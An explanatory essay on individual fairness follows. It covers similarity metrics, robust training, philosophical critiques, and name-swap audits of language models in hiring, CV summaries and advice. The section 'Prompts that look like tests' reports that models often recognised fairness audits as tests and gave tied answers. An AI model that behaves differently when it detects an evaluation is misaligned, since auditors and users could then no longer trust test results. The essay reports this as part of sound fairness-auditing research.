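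Mukherjee and colleagues mention the Apple Card as an example of the bias that motivates their work, but either side of that dispute could use FACE to support its own view. If someone supplies married couples like Ben and Anna as comparable, FACE learns to ignore the number of accounts because spouses differ in it, and it ignores that number even when comparing strangers. If someone supplies people with matching credit files but different household incomes, it learns to ignore household income. A person still has to judge which people are comparable in a few cases before FACE can extend that judgement to everyone else.

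### Training a model to resist irrelevant changes

Once a developer has a metric, they can train a model to respect it. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, did this with the Adult income data. They first fitted a simple model to predict each person's sex from the other characteristics. This gave them a direction in the data linked to sex. Their metric ignores differences along that direction, as well as differences in recorded sex and race.

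During training, the computer takes each person's characteristics $x$ and true income group $y$ and searches for the altered version that the model handles worst:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\,\text{loss}(x', y) - \lambda\, d(x, x')^2\,\big].$$

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for changing the person's record in ways that the metric counts. Changes in directions the metric ignores carry no penalty, so the search can make a woman's record look more like a typical man's. The model then learns from the altered record, with the original income group as the correct label, and the process repeats.

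To test the result, the researchers made two copies of each person, identical except that one was a husband and the other a wife, and counted how often the model gave both the same prediction. Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a metric from EXPLORE. The averages over ten runs were:

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Typical gap in correct classifications, men and women |
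|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 17.9 points |
| Sensitive directions deleted from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 14.5 points |
| Adversarial network | 81.5% | 80.7% | 8.2 points |
| Trained to resist changes | 78.9% | 93.4% | 6.8 points |
| Same, with EXPLORE metric | 79.4% | 96.6% | 6.5 points |

The ordinary network changed its prediction for about 15% of people when "husband" was switched to "wife". Training it to resist such changes reduced this to about 7% but lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, by four points. The adversarial network more than halved the gap between men and women but treated husbands and wives less consistently than the ordinary network did.

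A model that predicted a low income for everybody would score 100% on consistency, with a balanced accuracy of only 50%. EXPLORE's pairs came from the income data rather than from human judges. The researchers counted a man and a woman as comparable if both were high earners or both were low earners, which accepts recorded incomes as they are even if discrimination affected them. The husband-and-wife test would not detect a problem with Anna's limit, because changing "wife" to "husband" in her record still leaves her with one account.

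### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness can't define fairness, however good the technology becomes. One reason is that treating similar people alike isn't enough. A college that rejects every applicant does this, but students who would have done well there can still complain. Defendants can also complain if a developer raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

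Ben-David and colleagues' framework suggests an answer, because it counts only comparisons between people as questions of fairness. Under that definition, rejecting everyone would be wrong but not unfair. This is a consistent way to use the word, but it means a system can pass the test and still wrong everybody it judges.

Relying on human arbiters is another weakness, because people share implicit biases. Averaging many arbiters' answers removes random errors but not shared ones. If every arbiter sees a woman's application as slightly weaker than an identical one from a man, the average will have the same bias, however many arbiters there are.

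Fleisher's most basic objection is that the definition is circular. Before a college can measure whether two applicants are similar, it must decide whether family wealth should count, and that is already a judgement about fairness. The Apple Card dispute illustrates this, since the rule "treat similar people similarly" gave neither side a reason to change its metric.

The last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions officer can't decide between an applicant with excellent grades and one who has overcome great hardship. If the two were equal, one extra mark would tip the decision to the first applicant, but usually it doesn't. The officer is weighing things that no single number can represent, yet a metric requires a number. A regulator could use the smallest distance that any reasonable judge would accept, but this causes the same problem as in the example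 of Ben, Anna and Carla, where combining two metrics forced the bank to treat very different people alike.

Fleisher also criticises the approach of Yurochkin and colleagues, because a model that must ignore race and sex can't give an applicant credit for having overcome discrimination. Dwork and colleagues, however, designed their definition to allow such adjustments. These arguments are strong against individual fairness as a complete definition, but much weaker against using it as one check among several, a use Fleisher accepts.

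### Binns on individuals and groups

If every metric contains a moral judgement, the contrast between individual and group fairness may be less sharp than it seems. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real conflict is between views of why groups differ. In one of his examples, a bank's records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. One possible reason is that clerks gave men more time to pay. Another is that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can correct for them with either kind of measure:

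| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |

A college could likewise treat an applicant from a disadvantaged group who scored 1500 on a test as similar to another applicant who scored 1600. A rejected applicant from the advantaged group may object that someone with a lower score got in. Binns replies that this applicant is really disputing the college's assumption about disadvantage.

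He also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as unique individuals. Everyone with the same recorded characteristics gets the same result, so the method still generalises about a group, only a smaller one. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that Dwork and colleagues' definition is also closely related mathematically to base rate tracking, a group criterion that compares the gap between groups' average scores with the gap between their base rates.

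Binns is right that the moral assumptions matter more than the label, but the measures in each row of his table can still disagree. Suppose a college blames injustice for half of a 100-point gap in average test scores. It can add 50 points to the lower-scoring group's scores in its metric, whereas demographic parity would in effect correct for the whole gap and equal calibration for none of it. Among the eight applicants, a fixed bonus based on the gap in averages would be zero, but a threshold of 60 would still violate demographic parity. Equal calibration doesn't guarantee that similar people are treated similarly either, since scoring everyone at their group's average risk satisfies it.

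### What a public metric would reveal

Defenders of individual fairness can accept that every metric contains a value judgement and argue that this is a reason to publish the metric. A bank has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant, whether or not it writes the decision down. If it publishes the metric, customers and regulators can at least see the judgement and argue about it.

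The Apple Card case supports this reply. With a public metric, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson could have learned how little weight the bank gave to the couple's shared wealth compared with her credit file. She could then have challenged that choice directly instead of inferring discrimination from two credit limits. The New York State Department of Financial Services thought that better explanations could have prevented much of the confusion. Apple's website now lists the kinds of information that Goldman Sachs uses, such as disposable income and credit reports, but without weights, the list doesn't show how similar the bank considers two applicants.

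Publishing a metric would help less if software had learned it. A table of weights for 100 characteristics can contain 5,050 different numbers, and few customers could tell from them whether shared income counts. A bank could make such a metric easier to debate by also publishing the distance between the customers in a few invented pairs, including a married couple with shared finances and separate credit files.

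## Language models tested with swapped names

An auditor can avoid most disputes about who counts as similar by comparing two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name. The distance between the copies is 0 under almost any reasonable metric, so individual fairness requires the same chance of an interview for both.

Economists first used swapped names to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment that many later audits copy, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because an auditor can submit the same CV thousands of times at little cost.

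The name-swap test measures a narrow form of individual fairness, since it covers only pairs that differ in a sign of group membership. A model that is given no names passes automatically, even if it gives a lower score to every CV that mentions a women's college. The test also cannot show whether a model treats two different but equally good CVs alike.

### How averaging hides the changes

Suppose a model scores ten CVs. Five get 50 with a white-sounding name and 55 with a Black-sounding one, and the other five get 55 and 50. If $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores of CV $i$, then

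$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_i (b_i - w_i) = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{10}\sum_i |b_i - w_i| = 5.$$

The mean gap is 0, but the mean absolute change is 5 points. With a threshold of 53, swapping the name changes the outcome for all ten applicants. Half the CVs pass under either kind of name, so the selection rates are equal. The two sets of ten scores are also identical, so the earth mover's distance between them is 0. An auditor who pools the CVs therefore can't detect the changes by comparing whole distributions.

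Five applicants with Black-sounding names still miss an interview because of their names, even if neither race loses overall. These losses may also be concentrated in certain jobs, as they were in the pymetrics data.

For yes/no decisions, let $n_W$ be the number of pairs in which only the white-named copy passes, $n_B$ the number in which only the Black-named copy passes, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

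$$\text{net gap} = \frac{n_W - n_B}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_W + n_B}{n}.$$

The same contrast can appear in rankings. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a CV-matching model with 100 invented candidates and nine kinds of edit that signalled characteristics such as sex, age or disability. The shifts in score were within tolerance for every edit, but the average absolute change in rank was borderline.

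### Separating the name from chance

Absolute changes have the opposite weakness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different score each time. If a model's scores for one CV follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, two runs under the same name differ by 5.6 points on average. An auditor who ran each copy once could mistake that difference for bias. Chance differences tend to cancel in a signed average, but so do real effects in opposite directions.

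Auditors can measure random variation in a model's answers by re-running unchanged prompts. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a clinical program changed its action in 8.7% of such re-runs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. Their own audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of its 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for multiple testing. But these comparisons measured average differences, and the first of the audit's two studies couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

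Subtracting the re-run rate from the flip rate can badly understate the effect of a name. Suppose a model accepts a CV 60% of the time under one name and 40% under another. Single runs under the two names disagree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and two runs under the same name disagree 48% of the time. The subtraction leaves 4 points, although the name changes the applicant's chance by 20. If the two chances are $p$ and $q$ and the runs are independent, the excess is always the square of the gap:

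$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

A better method is to run each version of each prompt many times to estimate its distribution of answers. The auditor can then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two distributions in each pair and average the distances. For yes/no answers, this recovers the 20-point gap. For scores, it also detects changes in spread that leave the mean unchanged. Because small samples inflate the distance, the auditor should also compare two batches of runs under the same name.

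### Huang and colleagues: two measures from 2019

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this method on models that continue a piece of text. They measured sentiment, meaning how positive a continuation sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced more positive continuations of a sentence about a friend when the friend was a baker than when the friend was an accountant. With 1,000 continuations for each occupation, the earth mover's distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

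The full test covered 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half male and half female. For each category, the researchers wrote ten sentence openings and sampled 1,000 continuations of each opening with every country, occupation or name filled in, or 290,000 per model for occupations alone. Because a rating program can be biased too, they used three to rate sentiment, the simplest of which counts positive and negative words.

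From these samples they defined an individual and a group measure:

$$I = \operatorname{mean}_{m,\,a \ne a'}\, W(P_{m,a}, P_{m,a'}), \qquad G = \operatorname{mean}_{a}\, W(P_a, P_{\text{all}}).$$

$P_{m,a}$ is the distribution of sentiment for opening $m$ with the word $a$ filled in. $I$ compares versions of the same opening, while $G$ pools all the openings for each group and then compares the group with the whole set. Suppose male names always get 0.4 and female names 0.6 with one opening, and the reverse with another. Between the sexes, $I$ is 0.2 but $G$ is 0. Measuring the distance between distributions can therefore still miss bias if the openings are pooled first.

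The researchers also trained two models of their own, one on Wikipedia and one on news articles, with up to 708 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then added a penalty for representing two versions of a prompt differently. One form of the penalty covered the whole internal representation, and a narrower form covered only the part that predicts sentiment. People rated 50 continuations per prompt from before and after training with the narrower penalty:

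| Words compared | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and accountant | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| Libya and Iceland | 0.291 | 0.155 |

The improvement is large, and two samples of 50 can easily differ by 0.056 by chance. But the country figures show a bigger problem than is typical, because the researchers picked countries that drew the most positive or negative text.

Fairer text was often less relevant. For occupations, the share of the news model's continuations that closely matched the opening fell from 17.9% to 14.5% with a mild sentiment penalty and to 8.4% with the strongest. The broader penalty lowered it to as little as 5.9%. In an extreme case, a model wrote nearly the same passage for a sheriff and a designer, and the text fit neither job.

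### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. Each pair had the same education and work history but a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name. The models answered yes or no to a phone interview. The headline result is an average, the net gap, but the tables also give the number of pairs that changed in each direction. Adding the two counts gives the last column here:

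| Model | Only white-named copy passed | Only Black-named copy passed | Net gap in favour of white names | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

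GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality.

GPT-oss-120b has no significant net gap, yet it changed twice as many decisions when the names were swapped as GPT-3.5-turbo did, and five times as many as Gemma, which does have a significant gap. GPT-oss-120b accepted only about 13% of candidates. It rejected roughly 44% of those it had accepted under a white-sounding name when they had a Black-sounding name instead, and it accepted about as many only under the Black-sounding name. An employer that chose the model with the smaller net gap would pick GPT-oss-120b over Gemma.

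The researchers set the models' randomness to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but hosted models can still vary between identical requests, so these counts can't establish how many changes the names caused. Running each copy several times would have let the researchers estimate each candidate's chance of a yes under each name. Because the answers are only yes or no, that chance describes the full distribution.

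In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was significant after correction, which is good evidence against a large average penalty. But the comparisons are signed averages, so they could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Reporting flip rates alongside a re-run baseline would have helped.

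### Summaries that change with the name

A recruiter may read a model's summary of a CV instead of asking the model for a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 982,656 such summaries from four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each CV appeared under eight names, for men and women of four racial groups. In each summary, three sentences stated facts and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job.

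Swapping the name barely changed the facts, but it sometimes changed the fourth sentence. For a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same applicant had a Black man's name, it wrote of experience in "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". A program that rates how active and decisive a person sounds gave the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

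The researchers then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10, using 5,000 sets of eight summaries by Gemma. The flip rate here is the chance that two of the eight names fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 6:

| Material scored | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma | Scores 2 or more points apart, GPT-4o-mini | Scores 2 or more points apart, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% of sets | 8.1% of sets |
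| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% of sets | 20.6% of sets |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% of sets | 8.3% of sets |

With the original CVs, scores differed significantly between groups. With only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no significant group difference, so an auditor who relied on group averages would have approved the option with the least stable individual decisions. The practical danger is smaller if recruiters read the whole summary, which was about as stable as the CV.

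This audit reports averages and pairwise changes. The researchers also generated every summary twice, which provides a partial check for chance. When a new name produced an unusually large change in the tone of the fourth sentence, a re-run under the same name also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases. Much of the instability therefore affects CVs that the model would describe erratically under any name. Two runs are too few to estimate a distribution for each name, and the flip rates in the table still include some chance variation. Nghiem and colleagues conclude from the overlap that an employer can find many of the risky cases by re-running summaries, without knowing anyone's race.

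### An audit of individual decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) takes the pairwise approach furthest, though it tests a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, rather than a language model. The model predicts high incomes in the Adult census data as a stand-in for hiring. The audit changes a person's sex, race and age group to those of an advantaged group, scores the person again, and records how much the score rises or falls and whether the decision flips.

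Of 14,653 decisions, 8.0% flipped. Only 0.90%, or about 132 people, were rejections that would have become acceptances. The other 7.1% were acceptances that would have become rejections, more than half of everyone the model accepted. Counting every flip as a wrongful rejection would greatly overstate how many people were wrongly rejected.

Barach recommends that employers review the decisions with the largest score changes first. Reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group. But the audit has already calculated both scores for everyone, so it could list all 132 wrongly rejected people.

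The averages are also hard to reconcile with the method. Men's scores were 7.5 points higher on average with their real attributes than with the advantaged ones. Their sex was already the advantaged value, so it can't explain the difference. Age may explain it, since older people in the data more often have high incomes. The calculation may also have used a different baseline from the one described.

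A logistic regression gives the same score every time, so repeated runs would add nothing. Comparing group rates revealed a gap that the swap test can't detect. After Barach reversed every flipped decision, the selection rate for women was still only 0.449 times that for men, because education and working hours also differ between the sexes.

### What a name signals

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they tested suggest social class as well as race and sex, and that their design can't separate class from race. Names can also suggest age and religion. If a model gives an applicant named "Jamal" a lower score because it associates the name with poverty, the auditor may wrongly report a racial preference. The applicant has still lost points for an irrelevant reason, so the finding of individual unfairness holds even if the explanation is wrong.

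Using many first names per group helps, but auditors need to vary surnames too. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names per group but only one surname per race, so every white applicant was called Schwartz and every Black applicant Washington. Swaps between races produced extreme changes in wording more often than swaps within a race, and the researchers attribute this to the demographic contrast. But only swaps between races changed the surname, which could also explain some of the difference.

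A neutral edit can serve as a control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a test that inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same position in text given to five models. "Standing" lowered the average performance score by 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102, so adding a word does not by itself explain the effect of "Black".

Names are also only one kind of cue to a user's identity. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race with a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations generally produced little average difference between Black and white users, but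 dialect and labels often produced a larger one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap also depended on the cue.

Their measure of bias is a ratio of group averages. They also checked whether the answers for the two races rose and fell together from prompt to prompt. Many opposite changes would have lowered this correlation, which was about 0.99 for names. Each of these figures averages over many names, so neither can show whether a particular user would get different advice under another name.

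### Prompts that look like tests

A model may behave better because it detects an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names from different races and asked for a ranking, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked later what the request was for, they classified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is the sensible answer for identical applications, so this kind of test reveals little about how a model ranks real candidates.

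The researchers then disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. The models no longer gave tied answers, and only 2% of their open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test. The researchers still detected no racial gap, which suggests that the models' recognition of the test doesn't explain all the reassuring results. But for lending and triage, the test was too weak to rule out a gap as large as the one an earlier study found.

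Using real text makes these tests somewhat less artificial. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real ChatGPT requests under different user names. They could replay only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next. Swapping the name also leaves the rest of the message unchanged, so the method misses any bias against the way a group writes or the subjects it asks about.

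### When different answers are appropriate

A model should sometimes answer the two prompts differently. Medical advice can depend on a patient's sex, for example, and a story about a baker should differ from one about an accountant. In those cases the distance between the prompts isn't 0, so the auditor again needs a similarity metric. Tonneau and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on race or sex, such as whether unpaid overtime is legal in a given state. Their results therefore don't show when a chatbot should adapt its answers.

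Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried to distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. They used a language model to compare pairs of answers and classify whether they reinforced a stereotype, for example by recommending nursing to Mary and medicine to John. They then subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, so if 3% of pairs favoured the stereotype and 2% reversed it, the reported rate would be 1%. This removes chance differences, but it also removes real differences that reverse the stereotype.

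For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across random English requests, but it exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. The study found no significant differences in the quality of answers. Human raters agreed closely with the model's judgements about gender stereotypes but less closely with those about race. One of the harder race cases was recommending an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name.
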